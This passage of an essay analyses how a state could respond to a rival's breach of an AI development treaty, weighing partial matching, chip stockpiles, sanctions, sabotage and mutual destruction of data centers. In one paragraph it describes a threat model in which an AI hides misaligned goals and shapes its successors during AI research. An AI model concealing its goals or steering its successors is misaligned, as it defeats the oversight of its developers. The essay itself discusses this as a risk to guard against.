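A responder has more choices than keeping its cap or racing at full speed. It could match part of a breach, for example by building the data centers a race would need and leaving them idle. It could also keep all its own limits and act against the breacher's project. Either course might spare its people an AI accident, but both have drawbacks.

### A ladder of partial steps

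The steps below run roughly from preparing for a race to running one recklessly.

| Step | Danger it adds at home | Can the responder undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centers | None directly, but a later race would go faster | Yes, though their owners will resist |
| Stockpiling chips | None directly, but a race could start sooner | Yes, by destroying the chips |
| Resuming banned research | Dangerous systems become cheaper to build | No |
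| Training a larger model | Hard to know before testing it | Partly, because developers can delete the model but keep the know-how |
| Using it inside the developer | Loss of control, above all if it does AI research | Only while people can still shut it down |
| Releasing it | Mostly misuse | Yes if it runs on the developer's servers, no if anyone can download it |
| Dropping safety tests | Other dangers go unnoticed | Testing can resume, but it may come too late |

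A step's place on the ladder is a poor guide to how easily a government could reverse it. Resuming research is hard to reverse, because a method stays known once a rival has stolen it or a journal has published it, yet the step looks mild because nobody has built anything dangerous at that point. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban research of this kind. It cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years of research at that rate, a developer could stay under the old cap and train a model that would once have needed 27 times as much computing. Raising the cap by a tenth would give a developer only as much as about a month of that research.

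Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, equaled about two years of ordinary progress by itself. A responder that wants to match only a little would therefore do better to raise its cap slightly than to lift its research ban.

A hardware buildup is easier to reverse, because inspectors can count chips and owners can switch them off. The MIRI researchers think that if the world gave up its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might take a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence. A state that responds by stockpiling chips shortens that delay.

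The danger at home becomes hard to judge with a larger model. The MIRI draft forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, because nobody knows what scale produces dangerous abilities. Once a dangerous model exists, a government has to control everybody who runs it or trains a new one.

Using the model inside the developer is riskier still, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, warns that a clever system with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer had to. If the system was also doing AI research, it could shape its successors in the meantime. A responder could train a larger model but forbid its use in AI research. That would remove much of the danger, but also much of the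 benefit if the breacher was using its own model to speed up research.

A state can match a rival without releasing its models to the public or dropping safety tests. Plan A, in the passages quoted in *Executive summary*, advises against letting people download the most capable models, because users can easily strip out the safeguards and a secret project could build on the models. Dropping safety tests doesn't make a model more capable, although a government that is behind may badly want the weeks it would save.

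A state can therefore match part of a breach with much less danger than a race would bring, but it mostly gains readiness. It could prepare to race, and perhaps train one somewhat larger model while still running every test. If the breacher was doing more than that, the responder would still fall behind.

### Dry tinder

Readiness has a drawback that appears only if the race begins. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, also from July 2026, illustrates this with Kokotajlo's Plan A scenario. In it, the United States and China agree to stop AI from rapidly improving itself and to make frontier research public, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than around 2030. Meanwhile, they keep building data centers. Forethought compares the two countries to a city that halts a fire outside its gates and then builds huge, highly flammable structures to study it.

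In the scenario, the world's AI computing grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI self-improvement about five times as fast. If it would have taken a year without the deal, it would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033 and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

Methods also accumulate. Companies in the scenario publish their new algorithms, and the governments decide which are too dangerous to use. A state that broke away could adopt all the banned algorithms at once. By then, more companies and countries would also have enough chips to try.

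The figure for 2040 is hard to believe, because some experiments take days no matter how many chips a laboratory has. But even a tenth of the predicted speedup would leave people only about six days to react.

The harm from the stockpile depends on what would have happened without the deal. If a race was already 99% likely to end in extinction, a faster one can't be much worse. If the risk was only 10%, because a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual, the extra chips could let progress accelerate out of control and make extinction much more likely.

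The age of the agreement therefore matters a great deal to a responder. If the responder discovers and matches a breach in the first year, it joins roughly the race it signed the agreement to avoid. After ten years of construction, it would join a much faster race, and any data centers it had built as a limited answer to an earlier breach would speed that race up further. But holding back also becomes more dangerous, because a breacher that needed only a week might finish before the responder had decided how to respond.

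A commenter defending the plan's forecasts below Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* puts the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by 2040 at about 50%. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that building data centers during a deal makes sense only under certain conditions. According to *Executive summary*, fast progress has to bring large benefits, inspectors have to be able to check the data centers, and the plan for destroying them has to work.

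Forethought leans toward the opposite arrangement, which would freeze the supply of chips and let methods improve slowly. Governments that start this way can add chips later, but they will be very reluctant to destroy data centers once they have built them. This is compatible with the idea that hardware is easier to reverse than methods, because chips can be easy to destroy even when governments are reluctant to give them up, and no one can withdraw a method that has spread. Forethought concedes that methods are more likely than chips to reach secret projects, and that developers may find it safer to make AI more capable by adding computing power, because they could then keep using systems that reason in words people can read.

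A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed dismantling the chips, the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The reader thought rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, giving governments time to repair a broken agreement. The project replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A, but it worried mainly that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give its owner far more power in a world with few others.

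### Penalties that start small

A state can also respond to a breach by penalizing the breacher while keeping its own limits in place. Under the MIRI draft, a state that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The other state has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to clarify. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, can then order an inspection, and the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, require the violator to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. Protective Actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Except in an emergency, states should first try measures such as trade restrictions and visa bans.

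The early steps do the responder little harm. Sanctions hurt some of its own companies, and its rival may demand inspections in return, but none of this makes an AI accident at home more likely.

These steps are weakest against the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. An inspection needs the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Each also has a veto in the UN Security Council, where the draft would also have states seek help. A dispute between the two could therefore move quickly from a refused inspection to force, which any party may use on credible evidence, with the council reviewing it afterward.

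Parties to the draft promise not to retaliate against Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate. A state that bombed a data center in response to a breach would be relying on that promise from a government that had just broken another part of the agreement.

The draft treaty leaves a state almost no room to match a breach. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of chips, and the other parties may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence. A state that matched a breach would itself become a lawful target under the treaty. Still, the MIRI researchers acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

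### Sabotage and what spies can see

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would resort to sabotage even without a treaty. Each power would watch the other's AI work and use cyberattacks, missile strikes or other means to disable any project that threatened to give the other dominance. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

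Sabotage would let the responder act without building a dangerous system. If it worked, it would reduce both the chance that the breacher lost control of its AI and the chance that the breacher won the race. A cyberattack that ruined a training run might do this without killing anyone, and both governments could still step back afterward. The danger to the responder would be retaliation. The breacher might sabotage the responder's data centers, or a missile strike might lead to a war between nuclear powers.

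AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that neither side could see the other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centers are fairly visible, but a better algorithm may not be. DeepSeek's R1, which cost far less to develop than leading American models, surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Progress might also come too fast for spies to report, or from many laboratories at once.

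A government can't sabotage a breach it fails to detect, and if it acts on a false alarm, it attacks a country that has kept its word. In an example from AI Frontiers, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and Washington mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence. Closer spying would help, but it also creates suspicion, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal its methods.

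If the alarm turns out to be false, matching is somewhat safer than bombing a data center, which may start a war right away. A government that lifts its cap by mistake may set off a race, but it has a chance to restore the cap before anybody trains a dangerous model.

Inspections under an agreement would let each side see more of what the other is doing. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), reports an estimate that the two powers could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo expects the initial monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the data centers.

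These methods work much better against computing than against ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes large-scale computing as easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Sabotage therefore suits a breach that consists of a huge training run but does little about secret research, which is harder to detect and leaves nothing a missile could reliably destroy.

### Losing one's own data centers

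Plan A includes a less violent way to stop a state that breaches the deal, which it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending encrypted "continue" messages. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy the other's new computing, and any race would restart with roughly the chips that existed before the deal.

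This should carry less risk of a world war than ordinary missile strikes, because neither power would have to bomb the other's home territory. But a responder that destroyed the breacher's data centers would invite the destruction of its own, an enormous loss in a world where AI does most of the work and only 8% of Americans have jobs. Forethought argues that the destruction couldn't stop at data centers, because a country that still had chip factories and robots could soon rebuild. Most of the physical economy might have to be destroyed too.

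The comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading because fear of retaliation keeps a nuclear power from attacking, while in Plan A it could keep the responder from punishing a breach. If the responder raced instead, both countries would keep their data centers, and Forethought thinks many governments would choose to race.

China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario's figures for 2040, it has a little more than half as much computing power as the United States. Each country also keeps a reserve that its rival can't destroy, and China's is a tenth the size of America's. Punishing an American breach would leave China further behind. If the United States punished a Chinese breach, it would end up further ahead, so Beijing might doubt that Washington had acted out of fear of AI.

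A critique of the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, similarly suggests that a country whose economy depended less on chips than its rival's might destroy everyone's computing just to gain an advantage. The critique also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks over whether a new training method was dangerous. Kokotajlo replied that the team would accept a better procedure if someone proposed one, and that even without it the plan would be better than no deal.

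Weeks of argument could make a response too late if the breacher needed only days. The breacher could also copy its models and methods to another site before anyone destroyed its data centers. Forethought suggests that governments might eventually let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. This would get around a government's reluctance to act, but it would give weapons to the kind of technology the agreement was meant to control and leave nobody to catch a false alarm.

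### Risking a war to avoid an accident

None of these answers requires the responder to build a system that might escape, which is an advantage over matching. Whether they are safer overall depends largely on the chance of war.

Suppose, as before, that each side's project carries a separate 15% risk of a loss of control, so that matching raises the total risk to about 28%. If the state sabotaged the breacher's project instead of matching it, and the sabotage worked half the time, the total risk would be 7.5%. A government that considered nuclear war half as bad as losing control should then prefer sabotage unless it thought the chance of sabotage starting such a war was above about 40%. If a second racer added no danger, matching would leave the total risk at 15%, and that threshold would fall from about 40% to 15%.

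Sabotage looks less attractive next to milder answers. If sanctions and public exposure stopped the breacher one time in five, with no risk of war, they would leave a 12% risk of losing control. Sabotage would then be worthwhile only if its chance of starting a nuclear war were below 9%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show how sabotage could be better than matching and still be worse than a milder answer.

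This arithmetic leaves out the danger of losing the race, which counts in favor of sabotage. Sabotage that slows the breaching state protects a government against both defeat and an accident, while sanctions might work too slowly to prevent either.

The risk of self-harm is therefore a good reason to try inspections and sanctions before matching, and probably cyberattacks too if the evidence of a breach is strong. Missile strikes mostly replace the danger of an AI accident with the danger of war. That could be sensible, but only if it was almost certain that the breach was real and that nothing milder would stop it. Destroying both sides' data centers would carry less danger of war, but the loss would be so large and certain that a government might race instead.

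The milder responses all take time, and an agreement that lets chips and banned methods accumulate leaves less time to respond. A state with only a week would have to choose a dangerous response or do nothing.
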